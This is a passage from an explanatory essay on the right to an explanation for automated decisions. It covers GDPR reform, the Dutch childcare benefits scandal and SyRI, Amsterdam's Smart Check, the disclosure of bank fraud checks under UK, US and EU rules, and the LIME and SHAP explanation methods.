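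The first would let organisations resist access requests made for purposes other than data protection, such as gathering evidence for an employment dispute. A refused borrower who wanted to contest an automated decision would have a good argument for access, because the GDPR itself gives people the right to contest it, and the CJEU has held that Article 15(1)(h) mainly serves this purpose. Someone who wanted evidence for a sex discrimination claim would be in a weaker position, because the lender could say that the request had nothing to do with data protection.

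The second change concerns Article 22's exception for decisions necessary for a contract. At present, a driver or borrower can argue that automation was unnecessary because a person could have made the decision equally well. Under the proposal, that argument alone would no longer be enough. The invented lender could then automate its refusals with less legal risk, but it would still have to offer the applicant human intervention and a chance to contest the result.

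The Council of the EU, which represents the member states' governments, seems to have been less willing to change Article 22. In March 2026 the digital rights organisation EDRi reported in its *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) that an early draft of the Council's position appeared to remove the Commission's restructuring of the article. But the governments kept negotiating. A revised draft followed in May (Council of the EU, *Digital Omnibus*, 2026), and they agreed their final position on 21 October. White's *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* reports that they want to keep the GDPR's existing definition of personal data and make it easier to train AI systems.

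EDRi's assessment is evidence of where the governments stood in March, but it is not a reliable guide to how their October position would affect Article 22. It offers even less guidance on access requests under Article 15. The October position is also only the Council's starting point for negotiations. The European Parliament expects to adopt its own position in February 2027, as Cornelißen notes, and the two institutions must then agree on a text. Until a new law takes effect, companies must follow Articles 15 and 22 as the CJEU interpreted them.

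## Welfare fraud detection in the Netherlands: the childcare benefits scandal and Amsterdam's Smart Check

Articles 15 and 22 of the GDPR mainly protect people from decisions that computers make alone. The risk model that the Dutch benefits agency used from April 2013 to November 2019 selected which claims for childcare or rent benefit employees would check, but the employees decided what to pay. The model became part of a scandal in which the agency, then a branch of the tax authority, wrongly accused large numbers of parents of fraud. Many parents could not find out what they had done wrong. An explanation could have solved that problem, but it would not have changed the rules that turned small mistakes into large debts.

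### How the model selected claims

The Dutch state pays part of parents' childcare costs, up to 96 per cent for those on low incomes. It pays in advance and works out the final amount later, so a mistake in a claim can leave parents in debt. About 583,000 households received the benefit when the Dutch data protection authority examined the benefits agency's methods in *De verwerking van de nationaliteit van aanvragers van kinderopvangtoeslag*, published in July 2020.

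Every month, the model gave new claims and changes to existing ones a score between 0 and 1 for the risk of a mistake, as the Ministry of Finance explained to parliament in *Brief van de staatssecretaris van Financiën* (2021). Employees built the model from past claims that they had found to be correct or incorrect. It used features that were more common among the incorrect claims, such as a long distance between home and the childcare centre, and gave the most weight to those that best separated the two groups. The average score was 0.05, and more than nine in ten claims scored below 0.2. The agency aimed to check every claim above 0.8, and then as many of the next highest as its staff could handle.

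Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) describes the model as a black box that its own users could not see into. This was true of the employees who checked claims. Each round of training produced a scorecard with points for every feature, much like the invented lender's, and the data protection authority obtained eight of them. The model was opaque because the agency did not show the scorecards to the employees, the parents or the public, not because it was too complex.

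### The part nationality played

One feature was whether the claimant had Dutch nationality. On the May 2018 scorecard, claimants without it got 8 points and those with it got minus 1. Someone with both Dutch and another nationality counted as Dutch. Not being Dutch raised a claimant's score, but never enough by itself to trigger a check.

The ministry said the model included nationality partly because a criminal group had recently brought people from Bulgaria to the Netherlands and collected benefits in their names. Its other reason was that employees had found more mistakes in claims from people without Dutch nationality, who sometimes had difficulty applying. But a foreign parent's entitlement depends on living in the Netherlands lawfully, which the model did not check. The data protection authority concluded that the agency could have used less intrusive information and that its use of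 nationality was unlawful and discriminatory.

The agency removed the feature from the childcare model in October 2018 because it no longer helped to predict mistakes. In a second *Brief van de staatssecretaris van Financiën* (2022), the ministry acknowledged that another feature, the age of a person's citizen service number, was linked to nationality. The agency used the number's age to estimate how long the person had lived in the country. This feature might have looked harmless to parents if the agency had given them a list of reasons.

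A counterfactual explanation could have missed the discrimination too. The ministry found that people whose claims the model selected usually scored high on several features, so changing one feature would probably have made no difference. A single mother with a low income and no Dutch nationality might have learned, correctly, that the agency would have checked her claim even if she had been Dutch. The pattern became visible only when the ministry compared everyone selected with everyone receiving benefits and found that single people, people on low incomes and people without Dutch nationality were overrepresented.

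### What caseworkers and parents knew

Employees who checked a claim knew neither its score nor why the model had selected it. At the invented lender, this would be like giving a loan officer the applicant's file without the 530 points or the three items behind them, so the officer would know only that something had looked wrong. One advantage was that employees could not hold a feature against a parent if they didn't know it had raised the score. But they also could not notice groundless suspicions or report misleading features.

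If something seemed wrong, the agency asked the parent for documents. It delayed payment of new claims, sometimes for months. Amnesty says benefits were suspended immediately when a parent was selected, but according to the ministry, parents who already received the benefit kept the old amount during the check and lost only the increase they had requested.

Parents who asked what was wrong with their claim, or what evidence was missing, often got no answer. Amnesty writes that the authorities "consistently refused to clarify their decisions". The benefits agency's own study, *Resultaten van het onderzoek naar de gevolgen van de handmatige behandeling* (2024), seems to contradict this. Employees who had not worked on the original cases reviewed 600 childcare claims that the model had selected. They found that the agency had requested information in 448 cases and had clearly stated what it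 needed in 441 of those.

Both accounts can be true. The agency can send a letter requesting a childcare contract without telling the parent why it doubts the claim. It can also fail to explain what was wrong with the contract after the parent has sent it. The study also covered only what was on file and did not assess whether the decisions were right.

The agency received no complete reply to its request in 221 of the 448 cases. It sent a reminder in only 71 of those 221, although the law required one before it could stop a benefit. The agency's *Data-analyse uitkomsten handmatige behandeling na selectie door het Risicoclassificatiemodel Toeslagen* reports that the model selected childcare claims from 20,022 people between 2014 and 2019. The agency stopped the benefit of 9,108 of them, including 6,332 to whom it had sent a request but no reminder.

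Some parents did reply, but the agency lost or failed to record their documents and then wrongly cut their benefit. The agency also retrained the model on checked claims, so honest claims could be mislabelled as incorrect in the training data. An employee who knew why a claim was being checked, or a parent who knew the reason for the decision, would have been more likely to catch such errors.

Parents who challenged a decision had a reasonable chance of winning. In the 600 reviewed cases, parents made 67 objections or requests for revision, and the agency accepted 46. This rate can't be generalised to all parents, because the researchers selected equal numbers of claims with different outcomes. But only 1,559 of the 20,022 people filed an objection.

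### Full repayment for a small mistake

Suppose a parent's childcare costs €12,000 a year. The state pays 90 per cent, or €10,800, and the parent pays only €1,000 of the remaining €1,200. A proportionate rule might cover 90 per cent of the €11,800 actually paid, which is €10,620, and reclaim €180. Until late 2019, the agency could reclaim the full €10,800. The ministry confirmed that employees could stop and reclaim a benefit because some information was missing or a parent had left a small part of their contribution unpaid.

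According to Amnesty, if the agency had flagged a parent as a fraudster, and the parent owed more than €3,000 or had received more than €10,000 in a year, it automatically assumed deliberate intent or gross negligence. The parent could then no longer repay in instalments. Parents on low incomes received the largest benefits, so they crossed these limits most easily, and they were also the least able to repay at once. The authorities also had to recover enough money to cover the cost of their fraud detection, which gave them a reason to be strict.

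One mother, Dulce Gonçalves Tavares, received a demand for €125,000. Michiel van Nispen, who chaired the second parliamentary inquiry into the scandal, quoted her account in *Speech Michiel van Nispen* (2024).

The agency's study found no sign that employees had treated claims selected by the model more harshly than others. This suggests that the rules did more damage than the model, but it does not show that the model was harmless. The comparison group also consisted of people the agency considered high-risk, and the use of nationality made non-Dutch parents more likely to be subjected to the rules.

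Most victims probably got into trouble in ways other than being selected by the model. The authorities later recognised 4,451 of the people whose childcare claims the model selected between 2014 and 2019 as victims, but by June 2021 they had already paid compensation to 19,000 parents. Some parents came under suspicion in investigations of organised fraud, in which officials searched for claimants by nationality. After a fraud alert about 120 to 150 people with Ghanaian nationality, officials investigated all 6,047 Ghanaian claimants.

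### Where accountability broke down

Several bodies could have acted as a forum in Bovens's sense and stopped the agency, but each depended on information from someone else. An employee who does not know why the model selected a family cannot tell the parents. The parents cannot then show a judge that the suspicion was groundless, and the judge sees one family with missing papers instead of a pattern. The chain broke at several points:

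1. **Between the model and the employee.** The employee had to judge a claim without being able to question the reason for checking it.
2. **Between the agency and the parent.** Parents could object, but those who received no answer had to guess which payment or document to defend.
3. **Between the agency and the courts.** Judges could overrule the agency, but the Council of State, the highest court for benefit disputes, accepted full repayment as what the law required until October 2019. The judges knew this rule and upheld it.
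4. **Between the agency and its supervisors.** The deputy ombudsman questioned the nationality feature in 2013. After hearing the agency's explanation, the deputy concluded that the rules were not discriminatory by design but could be in practice, and the agency kept the feature for another five years. In July 2017 the tax authority told the data protection authority that it did not use nationality to select claims for extra checks. The agency's director admitted in April 2019 that the tax authority's answers had been incorrect or incomplete.
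5. **Between ministers and parliament.** In December 2021 the state secretary told parliament that the agency's own investigations of organised fraud had not used the model's scores. In April 2022 the ministry had to correct this.

The second inquiry's report, published by the Tweede Kamer, the lower house, concluded that members of the house had neglected their duties as lawmakers and encouraged the hard line on fraud. The first inquiry had already blamed the cabinet, parliament, two ministries, the courts and the tax authority, according to the tax publisher Nextens.

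Better explanations would have helped parents with valid claims who had sent the wrong document or whose document the agency had lost. They would also have given supervisors a chance to object years earlier to the use of nationality. But the parent who was 200 short would still have owed 10,800, however well the agency explained the debt. Publishing the method helped Robodebt's victims in Australia because it exposed a miscalculation, whereas the Dutch agency was often applying the rule as the courts then understood it.

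An explanation also can't help much when officials ignore what they learn. In 2016 and 2017, four advisory bodies warned that the benefits system could quickly get people into serious financial trouble. The National Ombudsman concluded in 2017 that the agency had been disproportionately harsh. That year Sandra Palmen, a legal adviser at the agency, advised it to compensate a group of parents, but her superiors set the advice aside. The chair of the first inquiry said in *Toespraak Chris van Dam bij de presentatie van het verslag* (2020) that ministers and senior officials had several chances to prevent, reduce or repair the harm.

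### Resignation and compensation

The first inquiry published its report, *Ongekend onrecht* (2020), or "Unprecedented Injustice", in December 2020, and the cabinet resigned the following month. The cabinet's response to the inquiry, *Kamerbrief met reactie kabinet op rapport 'Ongekend onrecht'* (2021), included a scheme to pay victims a fixed sum quickly. Parents whom the agency had wrongly accused of fraud were to receive at least €30,000. By June 2021, 42,000 parents had come forward. In December 2021, the data protection authority fined the tax authority for its use of nationality.

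A fixed sum meant parents did not have to prove their losses, but it gave them no explanation of what had gone wrong in their case. It was also hard to limit to genuine victims. In June 2026 the newspaper NRC reported that the ministry had wrongly recognised at least 20,000 parents as victims and paid each of them €30,000 or more. The ministry is not asking for the money back. According to Hart van Nederland's *Duizenden toeslagenouders kregen onterecht compensatie, hoeven niets terug te betalen* (2026), senior officials and politicians had ignored internal warnings, and genuine victims had to wait longer for help.

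The authorities have finished nearly all the full assessments of individual cases, according to the government's progress report, *Voortgangsrapportage hersteloperatie toeslagen over de periode januari t/m juni 2026 (23e VGR)* (2026). Many parents are now seeking additional compensation for their actual losses. They can list these on a government website or tell their story to a foundation, SGH, which works out an amount. According to Dagblad010's *Vertraging dreigt bij toeslagenherstel, Palmen grijpt weer in* (2026), four in five choose the foundation, although its offers take about three times as long.

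Palmen, whose advice the agency set aside in 2017, is now the state secretary in charge of compensation. She wants every parent entitled to additional compensation to have an offer by the end of 2027. SGH completes about 300 cases a month but would need to complete at least 675, according to Hart van Nederland's *Toeslagenherstel dreigt weer te vertragen, staatssecretaris grijpt opnieuw in* (2026). The state may also owe more to victims' families, because the District Court of The Hague held it liable for harm to the children of an affected parent in a judgment published on 25 November 2026. Van Dijk, Ergin and Mathlouti cited the judgment in questions to the government, *Een uitspraak van de Rechtbank Den Haag* (2026).

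### The SyRI judgment

The same court had ruled on secrecy in fraud detection on 5 February 2020, almost a year before the cabinet resigned. The case concerned SyRI, a system that let public bodies combine their data on residents to flag people who might be committing benefit or tax fraud. Amnesty notes that the authorities used it only in "problem neighbourhoods". Civil society organisations and two individuals challenged the law behind it.

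The court assessed that law under Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects private life. A state may interfere with private life for a legitimate purpose, but only as far as is necessary and proportionate. The court accepted that fighting fraud was a legitimate purpose. It then considered the lack of transparency when assessing whether the law struck a fair balance between that purpose and the intrusion.

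The government had not disclosed the risk model or its features, arguing that people could adapt their behaviour if it did. The court therefore could not check how SyRI arrived at its results, or whether it put people with low incomes or an immigrant background at a disadvantage. The law also did not require the authorities to tell people that SyRI had flagged them, so they might never know they had anything to contest. The court found the law "insufficiently transparent and verifiable" and held that it violated Article 8.

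The court treated transparency as a condition for intruding on private life, because without it nobody could tell whether the intrusion was justified. This is close to Lazar's argument that people must be able to find out whether those with power respect the limits on it. The judgment did not create a general right to an explanation, and the court left open whether SyRI's reports were automated decisions under the GDPR. It found the safeguards against the risk of discrimination inadequate, but did not find that SyRI had discriminated.

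### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam tried to build a fraud model, called Smart Check, that would avoid these failures. *MIT Technology Review*, Lighthouse Reports and the newspaper *Trouw* described it in an investigation published in June 2025. The model scored applications for social assistance, and employees were to investigate those it flagged for possible mistakes or fraud. The city hoped to investigate fewer people and treat them more fairly than when caseworkers relied on their own suspicions.

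Smart Check used 15 features, including a person's assets, earlier benefit claims and the number of addresses on file. The developers left out nationality, gender and age, and tried to avoid substitutes for them such as postcodes. They chose an explainable boosting machine, a model that learns from past cases but adds up separate contributions that a person can inspect. It resembles the invented lender's scorecard, except that a contribution need not rise or fall in a straight line. Employees could see what had raised a score, which staff at the benefits agency could never do.

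The developers then tested the model for bias by comparing how often it wrongly flagged people in different groups. The first version wrongly flagged people with a non-Dutch nationality more often than Dutch people, although nationality was not one of its features. As with credit refusals, accurate explanations of individual scores would not have revealed this disparity. The developers reweighted the past cases and retrained the model, which greatly reduced the measured bias.

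In 2023 the city tried the corrected model on real applications for three months. The model was biased again, but this time it wrongly flagged Dutch people and women more often. It also flagged more applicants than caseworkers did, but was no better at finding those who needed investigation. The people applying during the pilot were not the people in the training data, so a correction that worked on past cases did not guarantee fair results for new ones.

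The Participation Council, which represents benefit recipients in Amsterdam, opposed the project from early on. Its members doubted that the city should use an algorithm to look for suspects among people asking for help, and explaining each score could not address that objection. In November 2023 the responsible alderman, Rutger Groot Wassink, ended the project.

Smart Check was far more open than the childcare model, but its readable scores did not make it fair. The city discovered the unfairness by comparing groups, which required data on nationality and gender that the model did not use. Openness did make the city easier to hold to account. The city had set out in advance what the model should achieve, let critics examine the model, and stopped when the results fell short. Amsterdam went back to relying on its caseworkers, whose suspicions are harder to inspect than a list of 15 features.

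## Bank fraud checks and the argument for withholding reasons

The Dutch government kept SyRI's risk model secret because it thought people would adapt their behaviour to it. Banks can make the same argument about their fraud checks, and their case is stronger because some of the people they check are professional thieves. But a bank that withholds its reasons to avoid helping thieves also withholds them from the honest customers it has flagged by mistake, who may far outnumber the thieves.

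### How a bank scores payments and accounts

A fraud system scores each payment for how suspicious it looks, using features of the payment, the device and the account. Suppose the invented loan applicant's bank uses this scorecard and blocks every payment that scores 70 or more:

| Feature | Points |
|---|---|
| The customer has never paid this person or company before | 30 |
| The customer has never used this phone or computer before | 30 |
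| The amount is above 1,000 | 20 |
| The money arrived in the account less than an hour ago | 20 |

The applicant, who has just replaced a broken phone, pays a new garage 1,200 for a car repair. The payment scores 80, and the bank blocks it.

Banks can score whole accounts in the same way. If an account keeps receiving money from strangers and passing it on within minutes, its owner may be a money mule, someone who moves stolen money for criminals, sometimes without knowing it. Financial firms are closing hundreds of thousands of suspected mule accounts, according to Credit Connect's *Financial firms shut hundreds of thousands of suspected money mule accounts* (2026).

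An honest customer may be able to clear up a blocked payment with a phone call, but a frozen account can do much more harm. *Property completion delayed by frozen digital bank account* (Loc, 2026) reports that the digital bank Revolut froze an English homebuyer's £37,000 deposit, held in his wife's account, for nearly three weeks during a "routine security review". A bank may also close the account. Kyle Horn, a precious-metals dealer in San Diego, says that Bank of America closed his account with about $50,000 in it. *Frozen or stolen?* (Place, 2026) reports that he was still suing to get the money back 18 months later.

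The bank can also warn other banks. In the UK, many do this through Cifas, a fraud prevention agency with a large shared database. *DRN-6276164*, a ruling by the Financial Ombudsman Service, which settles disputes between UK customers and financial firms, explains that member banks can record a marker against a customer who has used an account fraudulently. How long the marker stays on the customer's record depends on their age.

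### Why most flagged payments can be honest

Suppose the bank handles 1,000,000 payments, of which 1,000 are fraudulent. Its system catches 90 per cent of the fraudulent payments and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the honest ones.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraudulent | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Honest | 9,990 | 989,010 | 999,000 |
| Total | 10,890 | 989,110 | 1,000,000 |

About 8 per cent of the flagged payments, 900 of 10,890, are fraudulent. The system correctly clears 99 per cent of honest payments, but there are 999 honest payments for every fraudulent one, so the 1 per cent it wrongly flags amounts to 9,990 payments.

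The bank could raise its threshold. If it then caught 70 per cent of fraudulent payments and flagged 0.2 per cent of honest ones, it would flag 700 fraudulent payments and 1,998 honest ones. About 26 per cent of flagged payments would be fraudulent, but the bank would miss 300 frauds instead of 100.

The bank could also keep the original threshold and question customers about flagged payments before taking stronger action. Suppose each of the 10,890 payments comes from a different customer, and staff clear 95 per cent of the innocent customers and, by mistake, 5 per cent of the fraudsters. That clears about 9,500 innocent customers, but leaves about 500 under suspicion along with 855 fraudsters. If the bank then closes the accounts of everyone still under suspicion, more than a third of the people who lose an account will be innocent.

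Those 500 people have a strong interest in learning the reason. They often know something the bank does not, such as that they have bought a new phone, but they cannot tell which fact would clear them. Karlan and Kugelberg object that the mistakes only an explanation would reveal are too rare to support a right. This objection is weaker here than in lending, because mistakes are common wherever a system searches for something rare, although a text message may clear up many of them.

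### A lost phone and a fraud marker

The Financial Ombudsman Service's *DRN-5971166* (2026) describes what happened to a customer it calls Ms A. In April 2024 another bank told Monzo, a UK digital bank, that payments of £1,825 into her account came from fraud. When Monzo asked about the money, the replies were mostly about changing her PIN and switching off facial recognition, though one said the money was a gift from a friend. Monzo blocked the account. On 28 April Ms A told Monzo she had lost her phone and was worried that someone was trying to get into her accounts. Monzo did not believe her. It closed the account and recorded a Cifas marker.

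She discovered the marker only after other banks had closed her accounts and she could not open new ones. When she complained, Monzo agreed to remove it. The bank had since noticed that whoever tried to change the PIN was using the phone in another country. It accepted that it would not have recorded the marker if it had paid more attention to her message. The marker had been there for seven months, and the ombudsman awarded her £500.

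The ruling shows that a correct fraud report can lead to a wrong accusation. The money was stolen, but Monzo did not have enough evidence that Ms A knew. If Monzo had told her in April what evidence it had against her, she could have challenged that inference before the marker cut her off from other banks. The ruling is not evidence about the accuracy of fraud models, because the case began with the other bank's reports and the ruling does not mention an automated score.

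In Ms A's case, the ombudsman required "clear, relevant and rigorous" evidence for a marker, and more than a suspicion. The Financial Ombudsman Service's *DRN-6276539* described a lower standard that required reasonable grounds for suspecting the customer. That decision left a Barclays marker in place after someone submitted an altered bank statement with a mortgage application. Under the lower standard, Monzo might have been entitled to keep its marker on Ms A until it checked where the phone had been.

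Both standards require more than an account of what made the customer look suspicious. Górski (2026) argues in *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Law* that refused borrowers need a legal justification as well as a technical explanation. Flagged customers need that justification at least as much. "New phone, new payee, large amount" explains why the invented bank blocked the garage payment, but it is not evidence that the customer did anything wrong.

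### What a fraudster could learn

Some explanations would help criminals. If the bank explained that the garage payment would have gone through at 1,000 or less, a thief with the same information could split 1,200 into two payments of 600. The first would score 60 for the new phone and the new payee. The second would score less, because neither would be new any more, and the thief would still take the full 1,200. By contrast, a loan applicant who reduces credit use by paying off a card at least has less debt afterwards. Counterfactual explanations are therefore among the riskiest for a bank to give about fraud, although they are among the most useful to a refused borrower.

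Secrecy gives only partial protection, because a criminal with many accounts can send payments of different sizes and see which ones the bank blocks. An honest customer with one account cannot test the limits this way. Still, if a bank published its limits, criminals would not need to test them, and the bank would have to change them more often.

Other facts are of little use to a thief because the thief already knows them. The table compares four things a bank might disclose.

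| What the bank could disclose | Use to a fraudster | Use to an innocent customer |
|---|---|---|
| Payments above 1,000 get 20 extra points | Can stay below the limit | Little, unless they want to dispute the rule |
| Someone used a new phone in another country | Little, if the fraudster was using it | Can report a stolen phone |
| The sender of a particular payment has reported it as fraud | May move the rest of the money | Can show what the payment was for |
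| The bank has recorded a fraud marker | Knows to use another name | Knows where to complain |

The third and fourth facts are of some use to a fraudster, but the bank can reduce the danger by choosing when and how to disclose them. It can hold the money before it asks about a payment, and ask what the payment was for before revealing what the sender said. It also has to check that it is talking to the right person. If Monzo had sent its evidence to Ms A's phone, whoever had the phone would have read it. Someone who has lost several accounts already knows that something is wrong, so hiding the marker for seven months protects very little.

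The risk that fraudsters will game the checks is therefore a good reason to keep limits, weights and detection methods secret, but not to hide the date and amount of a disputed payment from the customer who received it.

### Tipping off

Banks also have a legal reason to withhold explanations. They must report suspected money laundering to the authorities, and in the UK it is a crime to "tip off" a suspect. Section 333A of the *Proceeds of Crime Act 2002* prohibits disclosing that someone has made such a report, or that an investigation is under way or being considered. Either disclosure is an offence only if it is likely to prejudice an investigation and the person got the information through business in the regulated sector, which includes banking. The maximum sentence is two years in prison.

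Bank employees have reason to be careful. In July 2026 the Court of Appeal upheld a solicitor's conviction. Stephenson Harwood, in *Court of Appeal upholds solicitor's conviction*, believes this was the first appeal about the second offence. According to Mishcon de Reya's *R v Osmond 2026*, the court left open whether someone can commit that offence when the investigation is already public. But neither offence bans all explanations. Telling the applicant that the garage payment came from a new phone does not disclose a report or an investigation.

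Under US law, a bank must not reveal that it has filed a suspicious activity report, even to the customer concerned. The *Joint Statement on Suspicious Activity Report Confidentiality Considerations Regarding Communications with Customers* (2026), which the US Treasury's financial crime unit (FinCEN) issued with four banking regulators, says that revealing a report could alert suspects, discourage banks from reporting and endanger the people who file reports. Banks may still discuss the facts behind a report, including the dates, amounts and parties of a transaction. They may also ask where money came from and tell a customer that they are closing an account over suspected fraud.

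Withholding an explanation can also reveal that a bank has filed a report. If a bank explained every freeze except those it had reported, a fraudster who received no explanation could guess that a report existed. A bank can avoid this by giving everyone the same vague answer, but then customers it has never reported learn nothing either. The US agencies acknowledge that a well-informed customer may deduce from the facts that the bank has filed a report, but they still allow the bank to discuss those facts.

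The statement permits explanations but does not require them. The law firm Sidley notes that it creates no duty to explain an account closure, although banks can no longer cite report secrecy as a reason for saying nothing.

### Giving the reasons to an ombudsman or a court

A bank can let someone else check its reasons without disclosing them to the customer. In the Financial Ombudsman Service's *DRN-5954474*, HSBC showed the ombudsman how it had decided to close a man's accounts. The ombudsman accepted this evidence in confidence and rejected the man's complaint without showing him the evidence. The service's *DRN-6055541*, about an account that Barclays had closed, gives security information as an example of evidence the service may keep confidential. The ombudsman is a forum in Bovens's sense, with the power to order compensation, and is a suitable body to examine a limit like the invented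 bank's 1,000.

But an ombudsman cannot settle every case from the bank's evidence alone. The Financial Ombudsman Service's *DRN-6164429* (2026) concerned an 18-year-old who opened an account with Zopa Bank to sell tickets. The next day someone paid him £140 and almost immediately disputed the payment. He had already spent the money. Zopa closed the account and recorded a Cifas marker without asking for his side. He later produced screenshots of his ticket sales, which matched the sender's complaint that she had not received a service. The ombudsman concluded that there was too little evidence of fraud and ordered Zopa to remove the marker. The customer could not have supplied those screenshots without knowing which payment was in dispute.

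Secrecy can leave a customer in court arguing against a reason they have not heard. Meakin (2026), in *High Court Dismisses Injunction Application To Prevent Current Account Closure*, describes a man living on disability benefits who tried to stop Starling Bank from closing his two accounts. The bank had given him less than the two months' notice in its terms and cited only "regulatory reasons". On the day of the hearing, the bank's lawyer told the court that the National Crime Agency had notified the bank of a suspicious activity report about the customer's account.

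The bank won because its terms allowed it to close an account immediately if it suspected crime, and the court held that the report was a sufficient basis for suspicion. The judge therefore did not need to decide whether the customer had done anything wrong. Disclosure to a court protects customers much less against a bank whose suspicion is mistaken than against one that has no reason.

### The UK's 2026 rules on closing accounts

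The Financial Ombudsman Service received around 4,000 complaints about "de-banking", the closure or refusal of accounts, in one financial year, according to Which?'s *New rules to stop banks from unfairly closing your account*. A bank can generally give two months' notice to close an account opened before 28 April 2026 if the contract allows it, and the payment rules do not require it to explain why. For open-ended contracts made on or after that date, HM Treasury's *The Payment Services and Payment Accounts (Contract Termination) (Amendment) Regulations 2025* requires the bank to give at least 90 days' notice, explain the closure in terms "sufficiently detailed and specific" for the customer to understand it, and tell the customer how to complain.

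HM Treasury's *Explanatory Memorandum* (2025) to the rules argues that this will make it easier for customers to challenge a decision or find another bank. The Treasury expects the change to cost the industry £76.1 million over ten years, mostly for updating procedures and systems. This supports Vredenburgh's premise that institutions can provide explanations at a tolerable cost, at least where they do not have to protect an investigation.

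The exceptions cover most of the customers in this section. A bank does not have to give any notice, or any reasons, if it:

- cannot complete the identity and background checks that money-laundering law requires
- has reasonable grounds to suspect that someone has used, is using or will use the account in connection with a serious crime
- reasonably believes that the customer has probably committed an offence while supplying goods or services to others, and has used the account in doing so.

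Closures made under immigration law or ordered by the authorities are also exempt. If another law conflicts with the duty to give notice and reasons, the other law prevails.

The Treasury first proposed requiring banks to have a reasonable belief that a serious crime was involved, but lowered the standard to reasonable suspicion after the industry objected. Under the final wording, the crime only has to involve the account, even if the customer did not commit it. Even if Ms A had opened her account after the rules took effect, Monzo could have relied on the stolen £1,825 to close it without explanation.

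If a customer threatens the bank's staff, or gave false information when opening the account, the bank can skip the 90 days' notice but must still send its reasons without delay, unless another law prevents it. The rules could have applied this narrower exception to suspected fraud too, while letting banks withhold details that would prejudice an investigation. As they stand, a customer with a new contract who loses an account without notice can guess that the bank suspects a crime, but still doesn't know what to dispute. The rules also don't require a bank to explain a temporary freeze, so they would not have helped the couple whose house deposit Revolut froze.

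### Fraud detection under the AI Act and the GDPR

In the EU, the right to an explanation under Article 86 of the AI Act depends on the Act's list of high-risk uses. The entry on credit, as reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*, covers systems that evaluate people's creditworthiness or establish their credit score, except systems that detect financial fraud.

The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) limit the exception to systems whose main purpose is detecting fraud, such as a tool that looks for forged payslips. The exception covers such a tool even if the lender also uses its result to assess creditworthiness. Systems for detecting money laundering fall outside the exception, but they are high-risk only if they also serve to assess creditworthiness. A system that only blocks suspicious payments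 would not be high-risk even without the exception, because it does not assess creditworthiness and no other high-risk entry covers it.

If an AI system at the invented lender wrongly flagged the applicant's payslip as a forgery and the lender refused the loan, Article 86 would not entitle the applicant to an explanation. It could apply if the refusal were based on an AI credit score, so the applicant would have a weaker right to an explanation for an accusation of fraud than for a low score. The Consumer Credit Directive might provide that right if the payslip check formed part of the lender's creditworthiness assessment, but it would not help someone whose bank had frozen their account.

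Recital 58 of the AI Act justifies listing credit scoring as high-risk because it determines people's access to money and essential services and can perpetuate discrimination. Both concerns also apply to fraud detection, since a person with a frozen account cannot pay the rent and a model can flag one group more often than another. The recital does not explain why the law should treat fraud detection differently. Concern that people would game the checks could justify keeping some details from customers, but not exempting fraud systems from the Act's other high-risk requirements, such as human oversight. The Act makes no fraud exception for life and health insurance. An AI system that sets premiums there remains high-risk even if it can also detect fraud, unless, as William Fry's *High-risk AI in financial services* notes, the fraud check is really a separate system.

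The GDPR still applies to fraud checks. The Dutch authority's fine against Uber concerned, among other things, automatic suspensions for suspected fraud, so suspicion alone does not put a decision outside Article 22. If a bank's computer freezes an account containing someone's wages and nobody reviews the decision, the effect is probably serious enough to entitle the customer to an explanation under Article 15. The effect is probably not serious enough if the bank holds a payment and releases it after a phone call. If an employee has properly reviewed the freeze, the customer has no right to an explanation of the system's logic but can still ask for a copy of their data and have errors corrected.

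EU countries may restrict these rights to protect criminal investigations, so the copy may leave out a money-laundering report. A bank that wants to keep its detection rules secret has to let the data protection authority or a court weigh that interest against the customer's.

Domínguez de Olazábal (2026), a policy officer at EDRi, warns that the Commission's proposed changes to the GDPR would weaken access requests and the limits on automated decisions, affecting fraud blocking as well as credit scoring. Weaker access rights would matter more to flagged customers than to refused borrowers, because borrowers can turn to the Consumer Credit Directive for an explanation, while a customer with a frozen account may have only the GDPR.

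## Post-hoc explanations of credit models and the interpretable alternative

American and European credit law both assume that a lender can find out why an applicant was refused by its model. If the model is a scorecard, the lender can do this by subtracting points. A lender that uses a learned model with hundreds of features must either apply a post-hoc explanation method, most often LIME or SHAP, or replace the model with one that people can understand.

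### How LIME explains a refusal

LIME imitates a complicated model with a simple formula that only has to be right near one applicant. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, designed it to work with any model, since it needs only the model's results. To explain a refusal, the software takes four steps:

1. It makes thousands of altered copies of the applicant's data, one perhaps with an income of 28 thousand and another with credit use of 66 per cent.
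2. It runs every copy through the lender's model and records the scores.
3. It gives each copy a weight, which is larger the closer the copy is to the real applicant.
4. It fits a short linear formula to the weighted scores. The numbers in this formula are the explanation.

The last step means finding the simple model g that minimises

L(f, g, π) + Ω(g)

where f is the lender's model and π stands for the weights from step 3. L adds up the squared differences between the two models' scores, multiplying each by its weight. Ω is a penalty for complexity, which keeps the explanation short enough to read.

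For the scorecard, LIME would find 2 points per thousand of income, −1.5 per percentage point of credit use and −40 per missed payment, because these weights are the same for everyone. But suppose the lender switches to a learned model that works like the scorecard, except that it gives no extra points for reducing credit use below 30 per cent. Near the applicant's 60 per cent, LIME would still find −1.5 points per percentage point. The applicant might then expect that cutting credit use to 26 per cent would add 51 points, for a passing score of 581. It would actually add 45, and the lender would refuse the loan again at 575.

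Someone also has to decide how quickly the weights fall with distance. A wider neighbourhood would include more of the flat stretch below 30 per cent, so LIME would understate the effect of credit use at 60 per cent. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that a faithful linear explanation may not exist if the model is very irregular even near the applicant. LIME also creates the copies at random, so two runs could give the same applicant somewhat different reasons. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) identifies this sampling as a source of uncertainty.

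LIME can still reveal serious faults. Ribeiro and colleagues used it on a classifier that sorted online posts about Christianity from posts about atheism. The classifier got 94 per cent of its test cases right, but LIME showed that it relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host", which have nothing to do with either subject.

### How SHAP divides up a score

SHAP takes the difference between the applicant's score and the average score and divides it among the features. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, based it on the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for sharing a team's winnings among its members. The share of feature i is

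φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (|F| − |S| − 1)! / |F|! ] × [ f(S ∪ {i}) − f(S) ]

The terms have these meanings:

- F is the set of all features, and |F| is the number of features in it.
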